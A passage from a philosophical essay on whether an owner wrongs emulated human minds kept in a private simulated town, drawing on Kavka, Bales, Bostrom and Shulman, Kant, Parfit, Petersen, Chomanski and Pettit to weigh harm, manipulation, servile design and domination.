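In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a case that challenges this view. As Bales retells it, a couple who were not planning to have children decide to have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child's only alternative is never to exist. Suppose that life as a slave is still better for the child than no life. The couple can then defend their plan with the same arguments the owner uses to defend the town: the child would not otherwise have existed, its life is worth living, and the buyer is delighted. Kavka judged that the couple would still be acting wrongly, and Bales agrees.

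A defender of the owner might say that the couple's wrong lies in the sale. If they conceived the child, grew fond of it and kept it, it would be hard to say how they had wronged it, apart from having once planned to sell it. This is a reasonable point, but it does not help the owner much. If conceiving the child is innocent and selling it is wrong, the fact that the child owes its existence to the sale does not excuse the sale. By the same reasoning, starting the storyteller may be innocent, but that does not excuse anything the owner does to him afterwards, including putting him to use.

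Another possible reply is that we cannot judge the case fairly, because the word "slavery" brings whips and chains to mind even if we stipulate that the life is worth living. The town has neither. Bales, by contrast, trusts his judgement about Kavka's child more than his judgement about artificial servants, because people have long thought about human slavery. Both points have some force, since we know a great deal about slavery but very little about slavery that is better than not existing. We can test this reaction by imagining that the buyer is kind and the house is comfortable. The couple's plan then looks less cruel, but most people would still be appalled by it.

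If the couple wrong the child, we need an explanation that does not depend on the child being worse off. Bales finds one in the philosopher Doran Smolkin's work. Roughly, Smolkin holds that an act of creation wrongs the person it creates if it gives them a life that lacks some of the central goods people need to flourish. Autonomy is one of these goods, and a slave has almost none. On this account, we should compare the child's life with a decent human life, so the couple may have wronged the child even if that life is better than nothing.

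The storyteller's life looks doubtful by that measure. He has comfort and applause, but he does not control his own future and can't keep a friend for more than a month. Philosophers disagree about which goods are central, so it is unsettled whether the lack of lasting friendship is enough to make his life fail the measure. It is also unclear whether he lacks autonomy in the relevant sense, since he wants many things and Bales's servants want only to serve.

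Smolkin's account seems to imply that parents under a harsh dictatorship wrong their child, because they know the child will have little autonomy, and that an enslaved woman wrongs her baby, because she knows the baby will be a slave. Surely not all of these parents wrong their children. Bales replies that people have a strong right to have children, because raising them gives so many lives their meaning, and he sees no such right to create artificial minds. He also suspects that Smolkin's account needs an extra condition, that the creator must be responsible for what the created person lacks. Parents under a dictatorship would not meet this condition, because they did not set up the dictatorship.

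The appeal to responsibility is the more convincing of these answers. An owner might claim that the town gives his life its meaning, and it is not obvious how Bales could show otherwise. But the owner chose to build a town without exits and to schedule monthly resets. The owner is responsible for both the storyteller's existence and the limits on it, and could remove those limits at any time.

Bales claims only that there are strong reasons against creating willing servants, so the owner's defender can still argue that other considerations outweigh them. Thirty people in the town enjoy their lives, and many moral views count the creation of good lives as an important benefit. Someone who holds one of these views could admit that the owner wrongs the storyteller to some degree and still think it better that the town exists. This seems to be the best reply available, but it changes the argument.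 The owner, who began by saying that nobody was worse off, is now saying that the residents' welfare is a great good and has to accept what follows from that.

### If the copy is the original

The argument also works only if a copy is a new person. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is someone new or another instance of the person it was copied from. In their *Propositions*, they hold that being emulated can amount to survival. If that is so here, the perfumer who wakes in the town is the woman who agreed to a scan. It is then false that she would never have existed without the owner, because she has existed for decades, and she has an earlier life to compare with this one.

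Twenty days in the town may be a gain for her compared with lying in the archive for ever, but they are a large loss compared with her earlier life, when she chose her own work and saw her family. The owner will say that the archive is the right comparison, since her brain did not survive the scan and someone else scanned it. But suppose a doctor brings a patient out of a coma and then keeps her in a private house to test perfumes. He wrongs her even though she is better off than she was in the coma. Nobody would accept "you'd still be unconscious without me" as a defence, because she was already a person with plans and claims of her own when he found her.

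The narrower principle about creation does not help here either, because on this view the owner has not created anyone. The owner therefore has to maintain that the perfumer inherits her original's trained nose but not her original's claims. This position is consistent, since children also inherit their parents' features without inheriting promises made to their parents. But it makes the defence depend on a disputed theory of personal identity, so an owner who is unsure of the theory should be equally unsure of the defence.

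### Who should get the run-time

If the owner justifies the town by the good lives in it, those lives must also count when the owner decides how to use the hardware. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* helps explain why this could require the owner to give up a lot. Shulman and Bostrom start from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gets far more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. If morality requires the greatest total happiness, everyone else must sacrifice themselves to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could really be like this. They replace the insulting name with "super-beneficiaries", meaning beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

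Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Several require redesigning a mind, for example so that it never gets bored or has desires that are very easy to satisfy, which an owner who can run scans but not edit them cannot do. Two others apply to ordinary emulated people. The first is that they need fewer resources to live. A virtual house needs no bricks, and emulated people do not get cancer from polluted air. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would give 120 months of life instead of one. The second is that they can run faster. If a digital mind lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, Shulman and Bostrom think its gain from living longer should be measured in subjective years.

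When fifty copies of the perfumer work for a day at twenty times normal speed, for example, they live through a total of 1,000 subjective days. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling an emulation's speed would at first require close to double the hardware. If so, the computing used for one batch of perfume tests could instead run a single perfumer at normal speed for nearly three years. If her life is as good as the owner claims, it is hard to believe that a slightly better perfume matters more than three years of it.

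The owner can avoid all this by leaving the scans in the archive, so that no one exists to make a claim. Shulman and Bostrom report a similar argument from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks humans have a reason not to create beings whose needs would outweigh human needs. On a person-affecting view, there is no duty to create such beings either. But Shulman and Bostrom write that once the beings exist, person-affecting principles no longer complicate the question. The perfumer is then an existing person who could have more life or less. A simple utilitarian would conclude that humans should hand over everything to the super-beneficiaries, even if humanity dies out as a result. By that reasoning, the owner would have to give up the evening's entertainment whenever the town's residents could make better use of the machine.

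The same utilitarian would also object that the owner chose residents for their fine sense of smell, which has little to do with how much they would enjoy life. If the point of the town is its residents' welfare, the owner should have picked the people who would enjoy life most per unit of computing.

Most people are not utilitarians, and an owner can say that the hardware is private property. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many moral theories treat giving away one's possessions as admirable but not required, and forbid others to take them. That is a good answer to a stranger who asks for a share of the machine, but a poor one to someone the owner created, who cannot live anywhere else. Parents own the food in their fridge, but they still have to feed their children. If people could have a baby every few minutes, one option Shulman and Bostrom mention is to make prospective parents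 deposit enough money in advance to cover the child's needs. An owner could similarly reserve run-time for a resident before starting their scan.

The owner's closeness to these people may increase what the owner owes them, even if it seems to make ownership matter less. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that we owe more to members of our own communities than to strangers, which humans might use to justify keeping resources from digital minds. They reply that this view would not exclude digital minds who had become part of our social lives, for example as advisers or personal assistants. The storyteller spends his evenings with the owner, so it seems the view would not exclude him either.

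None of this requires the owner to hand over the whole machine. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian would consider the split almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it over 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything, because a digital economy would be so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous. An owner with one machine cannot count on becoming that rich, so would give up proportionately more by sharing. But talking to the storyteller at normal speed takes little computing, and the owner does not need the machine overnight.

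### Conditions for creating anyone

In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman do not oppose creating digital minds, or even designing their motives, but they set conditions. Whoever starts an instance of a mind with moral status must consider its welfare, even if somebody else developed the mind, so the owner of a simulation cannot pass the responsibility on to the laboratory that made the scan. They also think governments must regulate the creation of digital minds to prevent lives that are not good enough, because a profit-seeking company may lack a parent's sympathies. Since an owner could secretly imprison or mistreat people inside a private computer, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like child protective services.

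One condition is that if a mind can evaluate its own creation, its makers should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve of having been created. A life worth living isn't enough to meet this condition, since somebody can have a good life and still resent the way it began. But even an owner who cannot edit people could meet it too easily by selecting them. The traits that Feygin and colleagues look for in a candidate, such as kindness and dislike of conflict, are also the traits of someone who won't complain. Approval also depends on what the person knows. The storyteller would probably approve of his existence on any given evening, but he might not if he knew about the resets. And Kavka's child could grow up glad to be alive without approving of what her parents did. To protect anyone, approval has to come from a person who knows the facts, and it has to cover how the owner treats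 them as well as their existence.

Bostrom and Shulman see part of this difficulty, because they also want creators to avoid making minds that will probably be miserable, whether or not those minds would be glad to exist. They are particularly worried about minds engineered to accept misery, but the condition would also protect an emulated person who was not engineered, such as a man who has been unhappy for so long that he no longer expects anything better and says he is grateful for what he has.

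They also hold that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. This condition can apply even in a pleasant town whose owner wants a cheerful storyteller. If the storyteller grieves for a sister he cannot reach, the owner is running a suffering mind for entertainment, whether or not he meant the storyteller to suffer. The owner could let him write to her, if she is alive, or could choose someone who left nobody behind. The condition would most clearly rule out choosing a recent widower because his grief made the stories better.

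## The view that making people for use is itself the wrong

Suppose the storyteller left nobody behind, likes the town and is glad to exist. Many people would still object to making a man because he is amusing. Kant would say that the owner treats him as a tool. More recent philosophers, most of them writing about artificial servants, have argued that making someone to serve shows a vice in the maker, or that it damages the servant's ability to govern their own life. These arguments could be sound even if nobody in the town ever suffers.

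### Using people and merely using them

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Philosophers call this the formula of humanity. It allows some uses of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get a meal. Kant seems to have allowed no exceptions to the ban on using people *merely* as means, so on his view a surgeon may not kill one patient for his organs even to save five others. Kant wrote little about what "merely" adds, and Jonathan Glover calls the idea "both very important and very hard to pin down".

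Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, defines using someone as intentionally doing something to or with them for some end, and intending their presence or participation to help achieve that end. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to catch a falling child isn't using the spectator, who is only in the way. The owner clearly uses the storyteller, because there are no stories unless the storyteller takes part. It is harder to say whether the owner *merely* uses him.

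On Derek Parfit's rough definition, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a tool, ignoring their well-being and moral claims and being ready to treat them in whatever way suits our aims. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards a barista this way. The gangster would hurt her if he gained by it, but today he only wants coffee, so he pays and leaves. Parfit thinks the gangster treats her merely as a means but does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. An owner's courtesy toward emulated people is therefore weak evidence that they are not being treated merely as a means, because the definition also depends on how the owner would treat them if courtesy conflicted with the owner's aims.

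Ordinary events in the town would help to show this. When the storyteller has a headache and wants to go to bed, the owner can let him go or keep him talking. If he wants to spend his afternoons writing a history of the town that the owner will never read, the owner can give him the run-time for it or start him only at dinner. If he lost his gift altogether and the owner still kept him running and called on him, it would be hard to maintain that the owner sees him as a tool. The monthly reset is evidence that the owner does see him that way, because it erases the only thing about him that stops suiting the owner, which is that he gets to know the owner too well.

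Parfit adds that we do not treat someone merely as a means if moral concern governs our treatment of them in sufficiently important ways. On one reading, this means we must use people only in ways they would have sufficient reason to agree to. A healthy patient arguably has sufficient reason to die so that five others can have his organs, even if he also has sufficient reason to refuse, so a surgeon could, awkwardly, pass this test while the patient begs for his life. But the patient's reason to agree comes from the five lives at stake. Nobody's life depends on the storyteller forgetting the past month, and it is hard to see what reason he would have to agree to it.

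Kerstein develops another test from Kant's example of a false promise. A man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. The lender cannot share the man's end of getting the money without repaying it, because he needs it back to pay his own rent. You cannot share another person's end if pursuing it would defeat an end of your own that you would refuse to give up, even if you knew what their success would bring about. On this test, someone who uses you for an immediate end that you cannot share treats you merely as a means.

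The test gives different results for the storyteller's evenings and his resets. On most evenings he and the owner both want a good story well told. But the owner resets him to have a companion who never knows the owner for longer than a month, and a man who wants lasting friends cannot also want that. A known weakness of the test is that people can have conflicting ends without wronging each other, as when two tennis players both try to finish the year ranked first. But the players know the rules and chose to compete, whereas the storyteller did not choose the resets and may not know about them.

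Keeping the storyteller unaware that he is being used is not enough to make the use wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes lost young men who follow an experienced hiker down a mountain without telling him, because they are embarrassed. They use his knowledge and give him no chance to refuse, but it seems implausible that they wrong him. Unlike the hiker, who loses nothing by being followed, the storyteller loses a month with each reset.

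By either test, the owner was not wrong to want a storyteller. Kerstein (2023), in *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, quotes Ronald Green, who thinks we may employ people's talents primarily for our own purposes, provided we do so in ways they could also impartially accept. A man could accept being chosen for his stories, as an actor accepts being cast for his voice.

The owner may also be using the person who was scanned. Kerstein's definition leaves open whether we use people when we use their cells or data. But according to a review of his book *How to Treat Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he applies his ideas to researchers who use donated tissue for purposes the donors did not intend. The case looks much the same if a perfumer donated her scan for medical use and it ended up in the owner's archive.

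### A child conceived as a donor

Some parents whose child has a serious blood disease have another baby partly in the hope that its tissue will match the sick child's. Doctors can test embryos and implant one that matches, then give the older child blood collected from the umbilical cord at birth. Critics object that the parents are making a person for spare parts. Defenders reply that what matters is whether the parents love the new child.

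The defenders have the stronger argument, because a motive for creating someone does not determine how anyone treats them afterwards. The parents show whether they respect the new child by what they do once they have the blood. Whether or not the transplant succeeds, they take her home and raise her as they raise her brother. If they collected the blood and then gave her away, hardly anyone would defend them. There are also limits to what they may take from her. Collecting cord blood does a baby no harm, but taking bone marrow hurts, and parents who wanted a kidney from their eight-year-old would have to consider her interests as well as her brother's.

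An owner could treat the storyteller as good parents treat such a child, wanting him for his stories at first and later valuing him as a neighbour. The perfumer is treated much worse. The owner starts her copies to smell samples and deletes them a day later, like parents who keep a baby only until its cord blood has been stored. The storyteller's case is harder to judge. He stays for ten years, but the resets keep him as entertaining as he was in the first month, so the owner never has to decide what to do with him once he is no longer useful.

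The owner also has a much weaker excuse than the parents, who are trying to save a life. Creating someone also seems to increase our obligations to them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that we probably have extra obligations to artificial beings with human moral standing if we created them. The donor child's parents accept such obligations when they take her home.

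### A vice in the maker

The parents choose their daughter's tissue type but not her character. In a 2019 article about artificial servants with human-level intelligence, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski considers makers who choose what their servants will want. He grants that building such servants might do more good than harm, and that on some theories they would be fully autonomous. He still thinks their makers would show a vice he calls manipulativeness.

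Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice, following Aristotle's account of the virtues. Everyone influences other people, and a decent person has a sense of how far to go, with whom and for what purposes. A manipulative person is too ready to arrange things so that others will do what he wants. Chomanski argues that a programmer who gives an artificial person an overwhelming desire to serve has gone much too far. The servant may be able to reflect on its desires and could in theory choose another career, but the programmer has made it almost impossible for the servant to want one. On this view, the programmer is manipulative even if the servant ends up free and happy.

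Parfit's gangster poses a difficulty for this argument, because he also has a vicious attitude but does nothing wrong in buying coffee. Chomanski can answer that the gangster's attitude plays no part in the purchase, whereas giving someone an overwhelming desire to serve is itself an excessive way of steering them. This answer seems fair, but it makes the argument depend on what the maker does to the servant's desires as well as on the maker's wish for a servant.

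*Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…* lists reasons for thinking it wrong to build servile artificial persons, including manipulativeness, interference in their autonomy, and the loss of a chance to fulfil their potential. But it argues that this wrong does not justify making the practice a crime. Someone could likewise think the owner is wrong to fill the town and still not want the police to intervene.

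### Servants who want nothing else

Bales thinks the makers also wrong the servants themselves by impairing their autonomy. He describes servants with six features, most of which remove a common objection to slavery.

1. They are about as cognitively sophisticated as humans.
2. They are mere servants, with no desires unrelated to serving.
3. Serving makes them happy.
4. Their work never requires them to do anything immoral.
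5. Nobody coerces them. They could leave at any time but don't want to.
6. They come into existence wanting to serve, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires.

All the desires of a servant of this kind derive from someone else's. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and cooks because a human wants to eat. Bales doubts that anyone can be self-governing if they must always check what another person wants before they know what to do.

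Bales compares the servant with an utterly devoted wife whom the philosopher Thomas Hill imagined in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and makes love whenever he is in the mood. Bales judges that her servility impairs her autonomy, and he would say much the same of a father who was as servile towards his children. Even the most servile human has some independent wishes and the artificial servants have none, so he thinks their autonomy is more deeply impaired than hers. One could object that the servants are better off, because servility may thwart the wife's other wishes and they have no other wishes to thwart. Bales replies that a lack of independent desires can hardly make a mind more independent. He is right, although the servant may still suffer less frustration than the wife.

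Bales explains these judgements with the idea, which some philosophers accept, that autonomy requires self-respect. People must believe that they matter and also respond to that value when they decide what to do. The wife doesn't respond to it, and neither does a servant who takes every reason for acting from its master. The servant's dependence is also one-sided, since the master's life is about other things.

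Bales is just as concerned with how the servants came to want what they want. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two students, industrious Ann and easygoing Beth, who is also thriving. A dean who disapproves of Beth has her hypnotised until she is Ann's psychological twin. It is natural to say that only Ann is autonomous, even though the two now think alike. If so, autonomy depends on a person's history as well as their present state of mind. Bales calls this requirement procedural independence, meaning that our mental states must have developed with enough independence from illegitimate outside influences.

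Everybody's desires have outside causes, from genes to parents, so Bales needs to say which causes are illegitimate. On Mele's account, as Bales reads it, a maker compels a newly created being by giving it a desire so deep that the being could never in practice shed it. Humans may start with a few such desires, such as the desire for food, but they can lose or change many of their others and acquire new ones, while the servants have only the desire they cannot shed. Bales prefers an account on which an influence is illegitimate if it disrespects the person's agency. The laws of physics don't threaten autonomy on this account because they cannot disrespect anyone, but a maker who directs someone's whole will toward the maker's own wishes does show disrespect, especially if the resulting person lacks self-respect.

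Bales acknowledges that he is making a controversial assumption, that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relationships. Someone who thinks that only a person's present state of mind matters will say that Beth is as autonomous as Ann, and may say the same of a happy servant. The example of Ann and Beth makes that view uncomfortable to hold but does not refute it.

### The cow, the butler and the probe

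Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reach a similar conclusion through examples. In one, from Douglas Adams, a talking cow introduces itself to restaurant diners as the dish of the day. It wants them to eat it and will be horribly disappointed if they order salad. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that a creature this intelligent ought to see that its life is worth more than somebody's dinner. They blame its makers for giving it too little self-respect to see this.

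Another example is Robo-Jeeves, a robot butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. If his owner prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, the butler has to adopt the same irrational preferences. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that anyone who makes an artificial being with human moral standing should give it an appropriate sense of its own value. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humanlike*, adds that such beings should be able and inclined to rebel if mistreated.

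Schwitzgebel and Garza find it harder to judge Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built to plunge into the Sun and send back data. It sets out as soon as it wakes and dies three days later in ecstasy. It isn't obeying anyone's whims, and a passionate scientist might make the same sacrifice. They compare it with Second Probe, which robot parents raise and send to school. It starts with childish values, matures slowly, becomes a solar scientist and eventually makes the same dive for the same reasons. By then the two may be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza still think Second Probe acts more autonomously, because it had years to consider other ways of living. They conclude that makers owe any being with a human capacity to reflect on its values an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change those values.

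Schwitzgebel and Garza offer these policies as guidelines with possible exceptions, and they recommend caution to makers who are unsure which moral theory is true. Makers should avoid anything that is heinous under one well-supported theory, even if another theory permits it. Some utilitarian theories, for example, might permit people to enslave and kill artificial persons for pleasure if the total balance of happiness were positive. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that caution is easier to justify when nothing terrible happens if we refrain, which is true of leaving the owner's town empty.

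### The case for designing servants

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) argued that it could be permissible to design robots that want to serve human ends, even robots as intelligent as we are. He was opposing what he described as a consensus that such robots would be slaves in a new form. A common objection was that it would then also be permissible to engineer humans who are eager to serve. He replied that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong.

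As Schwitzgebel and Garza summarise it, his defence is meant to satisfy people with very different moral theories. The servants enjoy their work, so a utilitarian has little to object to. Their desires are coherent and strong enough to survive careful reflection, so a Kantian cannot easily claim that anyone has overridden their will. They can think about their long-term interests as well as anybody, and they still choose to serve. In this respect they are like a cheerful employee who likes washing dishes for a living, whom nobody pities.

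Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, also puts little weight on the feeling that something must be wrong, because such reactions have a poor record. He compares the robots to labradors, which breeders shaped to enjoy retrieving because it made hunting easier. Few people think the breeders wronged the dogs by doing this. If humans may instill a desire in a dog for their own purposes, it isn't obvious why doing the same to a robot would be an outrage. Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, even argues that designing a robot to serve humans sexually may be very good for the robot.

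Petersen's defenders can add that nobody chooses their first desires. Humans evolved to crave sugar and company, whether or not these cravings make them happy, and it would be odd if a desire were less one's own because somebody had chosen it with care. Bales partly agrees. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if he learned that a god had designed him, and he thinks a maker can choose someone's goals without harming their autonomy if the maker wants them to flourish and leaves them plenty of freedom in how to do so.

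He responds to the comparison by arguing that labradors are not willing servants in his sense. They have plenty of desires that do not depend on human whims, and even their wish to fetch often outlasts the human's wish to throw. They are also less sophisticated than humans, so respecting a dog's agency probably requires something different. As for gut reactions, he notes that instinctive sympathy has helped drive many desirable moral revolutions, and that our judgements about servitude can be reflective.

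The reply about labradors works, but accepting it means granting much of Petersen's position. If breeding labradors is acceptable because they want things besides fetching, then it might also be acceptable to build a robot that loved laundry, chess and its friends, even if its makers gave it the love of laundry for their own convenience. Bales grants something like this when he discusses Mele's account, which would allow makers to ensure that artificial beings serve humans to some extent. His case is therefore strongest against making servants with no life outside their service. Both philosophers acknowledge at the end that they may be wrong.

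### People with a past of their own

Kant's formula applies unchanged to the storyteller, because an emulated person is a person. The arguments about servants are harder to apply to him, because his love of stories comes from a childhood, a family and years of practice that the owner had nothing to do with, and he would tell stories to anyone who listened.

Three of Bales's six assumptions are false of the emulated man. He is not a mere servant, since most of his desires have nothing to do with the owner. He did not wake in the town wanting to serve. He may well want to leave but be unable to, unlike the artificial servants, who could leave but don't want to. So his desires are not derivative, and he has as much self-respect as his original had. The owner has not given him a desire he cannot shed, or directed his will toward any end. Much the same is true of the perfumer, who has more in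 common with Petersen's labradors than with a willing servant. She probably enjoys telling two resins apart more than the owner enjoys hearing the result, and she wants other things too.

Bales's argument does not apply to the storyteller, because he has wishes of his own. But this does little to excuse the owner, because the town frustrates those wishes. A maker who can write a servant's desires does not need walls, resets or secrets. The owner cannot write anyone's desires, so has to control their circumstances instead.

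One of Bales's doubts about his own argument also doesn't apply to emulated humans. He worries that he may be anthropomorphising, because artificial minds might not need autonomy, or might need a different kind. But attributing human needs to an emulated human is not a mistake. Even if autonomy matters only because of some feature of human psychology or culture, it matters to the storyteller, whose psychology is human and who remembers growing up in a human culture.

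If a copy is a new person, the emulated storyteller did not live through the childhood he remembers, and his values were complete from the start, like Sun Probe's. This makes no difference on Bales's account, because no one shaped those values disrespectfully, whoever lived through the years that produced them. It might matter on Schwitzgebel and Garza's account, because they want such a being to have a chance to examine its values for itself. He could still have that chance if he lived through his ten years in the town without interruption. But he never has more than a month, and people usually take longer than that to change their minds about how to live.

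### Choosing the most compliant scan

An owner who cannot write a desire to serve into an emulated person can look for somebody who already has one. For example, an owner with an archive of 50,000 scans could test how readily each person goes along with what others want, then start the emulation of whoever scores highest.

Arguably, this owner has designed nobody. When a director casts a tall actor, the casting explains why there is a tall man on stage, but not why he is tall. Similarly, the search explains why the town contains someone so compliant, but his temperament and upbringing explain why he is compliant. Bales holds that a maker impairs someone's autonomy if the person has their desires because this serves the maker's interests. That condition seems not to be met here, since the man from the archive would have been just as compliant if the owner had never been born.

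But the actor exists whether or not he gets the part, whereas this man, if a copy is a new person, exists only because the owner wanted somebody who wouldn't argue. Suppose that a robot maker generated 50,000 artificial minds at random, kept the keenest servant and discarded the rest. The result could be the same as if the maker had written the desire to serve line by line, and it would be strange if only the writing were wrong. Choosing can therefore achieve much of what designing can, and more as the archive grows. But an archive of human scans contains only people who have lived human lives, and even the most servile of them wants some things for their own sake, so the owner might find Hill's deferential wife there but not one of Bales's servants.

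Suppose she has the highest score. It would be a poor defence for the owner to say, truthfully, that other people had made her servile and her autonomy was already impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which one person drugs a victim, and another, who knew nothing about the drugging, finds him unconscious and assaults him. The attacker did not cause the victim's helplessness but obviously treats him merely as a means. The owner is less brutal but also takes advantage of a weakness that somebody else caused, and does so by starting a new person who has it.

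Chomanski's objection applies more directly, because it concerns the maker's attitude. An owner who wants a good storyteller may not care how obedient he is, but one who wants obedience is trying to settle in advance how another person will choose, much as Baron's manipulative person does. Chomanski thinks it would be manipulative to build an AI that was 80 per cent likely to choose a life of service, though he concedes that any threshold may be arbitrary. A threshold for selection is equally hard to set. Few people would blame an employer for preferring agreeable people, and Feygin and colleagues had sensible reasons for wanting a kind volunteer who dislikes conflict. Selection becomes more objectionable as the owner gives more weight to compliance, and it is plainly objectionable if the owner passes over better storytellers because they might complain. If Schwitzgebel is right that artificial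 persons should be inclined to rebel against mistreatment, an owner who screens out everyone with that inclination is doing something close to what Schwitzgebel warns against.

Bostrom and Shulman also worry that if there is a market for compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. Among biological humans, workers who refuse unreasonable orders give some protection to everyone, including their very compliant colleagues. There would be no such workers in a town that the owner has filled with copies of the most compliant person in the archive.

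### Changing what people want

Resets let an owner go beyond selection without editing anyone. The storyteller starts each month with no memory of the earlier ones. By the fortieth month, the owner knows which remark wins his trust and which excuse stops him asking what lies beyond the town. If a month begins badly, the owner can reset him early and try a different approach. The owner is shaping the desires of someone who already exists, by repeated experiment, and the storyteller cannot learn to resist because he forgets every attempt. This is manipulation in the ordinary sense, so Chomanski's objection applies fully. It also threatens procedural independence, even though the storyteller arrived with entirely his own desires.

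If owners learn to edit people reliably, they could do all this much faster. Removing the wish to leave from a man whose emulation is already running would be like the dean's treatment of Beth. Mele's objection would apply directly, because the edit bypasses the man's own capacity to control his mental life. The owner might try to avoid this objection by editing the stored scan before starting it. The owner could then say that nobody loses the wish to leave, because the man who wakes in the town has never had it.

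That is false if the copy is the original, since the owner has then done to a sleeping man what the dean did to Beth. If the copy is someone new, he resembles Bales's servants in that his maker adjusted his desires for the maker's own convenience. On Mele's account he might still be autonomous on the whole, since he keeps many desires that he can revise. On Bales's account the edit is disrespectful, since its purpose is to fit the man's will to the owner's. Editing early therefore helps the owner's case somewhat but doesn't clear him of wrongdoing.

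How much freedom a small edit takes away is an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* considers whether everyday manipulation might do on a limited scale what the wholesale manipulation in thought experiments about free will does completely. Few philosophers have explored the connection. If there is one, a man who has lost only his wish to leave may be free in everything except the one matter that the owner cares about.

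Some edits might still be acceptable. Suppose the storyteller did leave a sister behind, and the owner could dull his grief for her. Bales allows for makers who choose someone's desires with that person's flourishing in mind, and the storyteller would suffer less. He would also stop asking to write to her, which would suit the owner. The owner may not be able to tell which motive is decisive, and the storyteller's contentment afterwards wouldn't show which it was. A careful owner would describe the edit to him while he is still grieving and let him refuse it.

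## The view that the owner's power is the wrong

An owner who describes an edit to the storyteller and accepts his refusal has behaved well. But the owner could have made the edit anyway, and still can. The storyteller keeps his memories, his house and his free afternoons only because the owner lets him. Some philosophers think this dependence wrongs him even if the owner never takes advantage of it.

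### The kindly master

The idea comes from ancient Rome. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on the will of a master, the *dominus*. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes their example of a slave with a kind master. The slave may do much as he likes, but the Romans did not consider him free because he needed his master's permission.

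Pettit defines domination in terms of interference. You interfere with someone's choice if you remove one of their options, replace it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it to them, or credibly threaten to do any of these things. You dominate the choice if you have the power to interfere in it more or less at will, whether or not you ever do. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit writes that she has latitude but not liberty, because what she can say still depends on the employer's will.

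Power over a trivial choice may not matter much, but Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. His examples include managing your own affairs, associating with others, moving house and getting material resources. The owner of the simulated town has power over all of these. The residents cannot move away, and they can visit one another only while the owner keeps the streets running. If the owner conceals the resets while the storyteller makes plans for next year, the owner is also misrepresenting the storyteller's options, which is interference and not just the power to interfere.

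The storyteller may not know any of this, but on Pettit's account people can be dominated without noticing it. Someone who discovers that they used to be in another person's power will recognise that they were not fully free at the time. Pettit contrasts this with Niko Kolodny's view that the more basic complaint is about being made someone's inferior. As Pettit reads him, this happens only if the weaker person in some way registers the other's greater power, for example by fearing it or being grateful that the other has not used it. If so, a storyteller who takes the owner for an ordinary neighbour is not yet the owner's inferior, but would become so on learning the truth. It would be odd if the owner could cure the wrong by lying, so Pettit's account seems to fit this case better.

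Pettit thinks people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Some of that protection can come from social pressure rather than law. A rich man, for example, may leave his poorer neighbours alone because he would lose their respect if he bullied them. Social pressure does little in the town, because the only witnesses to the owner's behaviour are people the owner can switch off.

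### One provider and no exit

Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, offers a more exact way to describe the residents' dependence. He imagines people stuck at different depths in a pit, where mudslides hit those lower down hardest. They are vulnerable to mud, but not to one another. Now suppose that someone higher up has a rope and could easily throw it to the person below. Whether she escapes now depends on whether he is willing to throw it, so she is vulnerable to him as well. Vrousalis gives three conditions that together are enough for vulnerability of this second kind:

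1. The person lacks something they need in order to flourish.
2. They can get it only from one particular person or group.
3. That person or group can withhold it at their own discretion.

All thirty residents meet these conditions. They have run-time for today but none saved for tomorrow, and without it they cannot eat, talk or think. Only the owner can supply it, and the owner can refuse without giving a reason. Their neighbours cannot help, since they depend on the same machine.

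In a 2022 article on emulated people, Chomanski treats these conditions as matters of degree. People are less vulnerable if several independent suppliers can provide what they need, if they could manage without it, or if rules limit when a supplier may refuse. A village with one privately owned well is more vulnerable than a village with three, and a law against cutting off water would help both. The residents of the simulation are near the extreme on all three counts, because they have only one supplier, they depend on it for their existence, and only the owner's character limits the owner's discretion.

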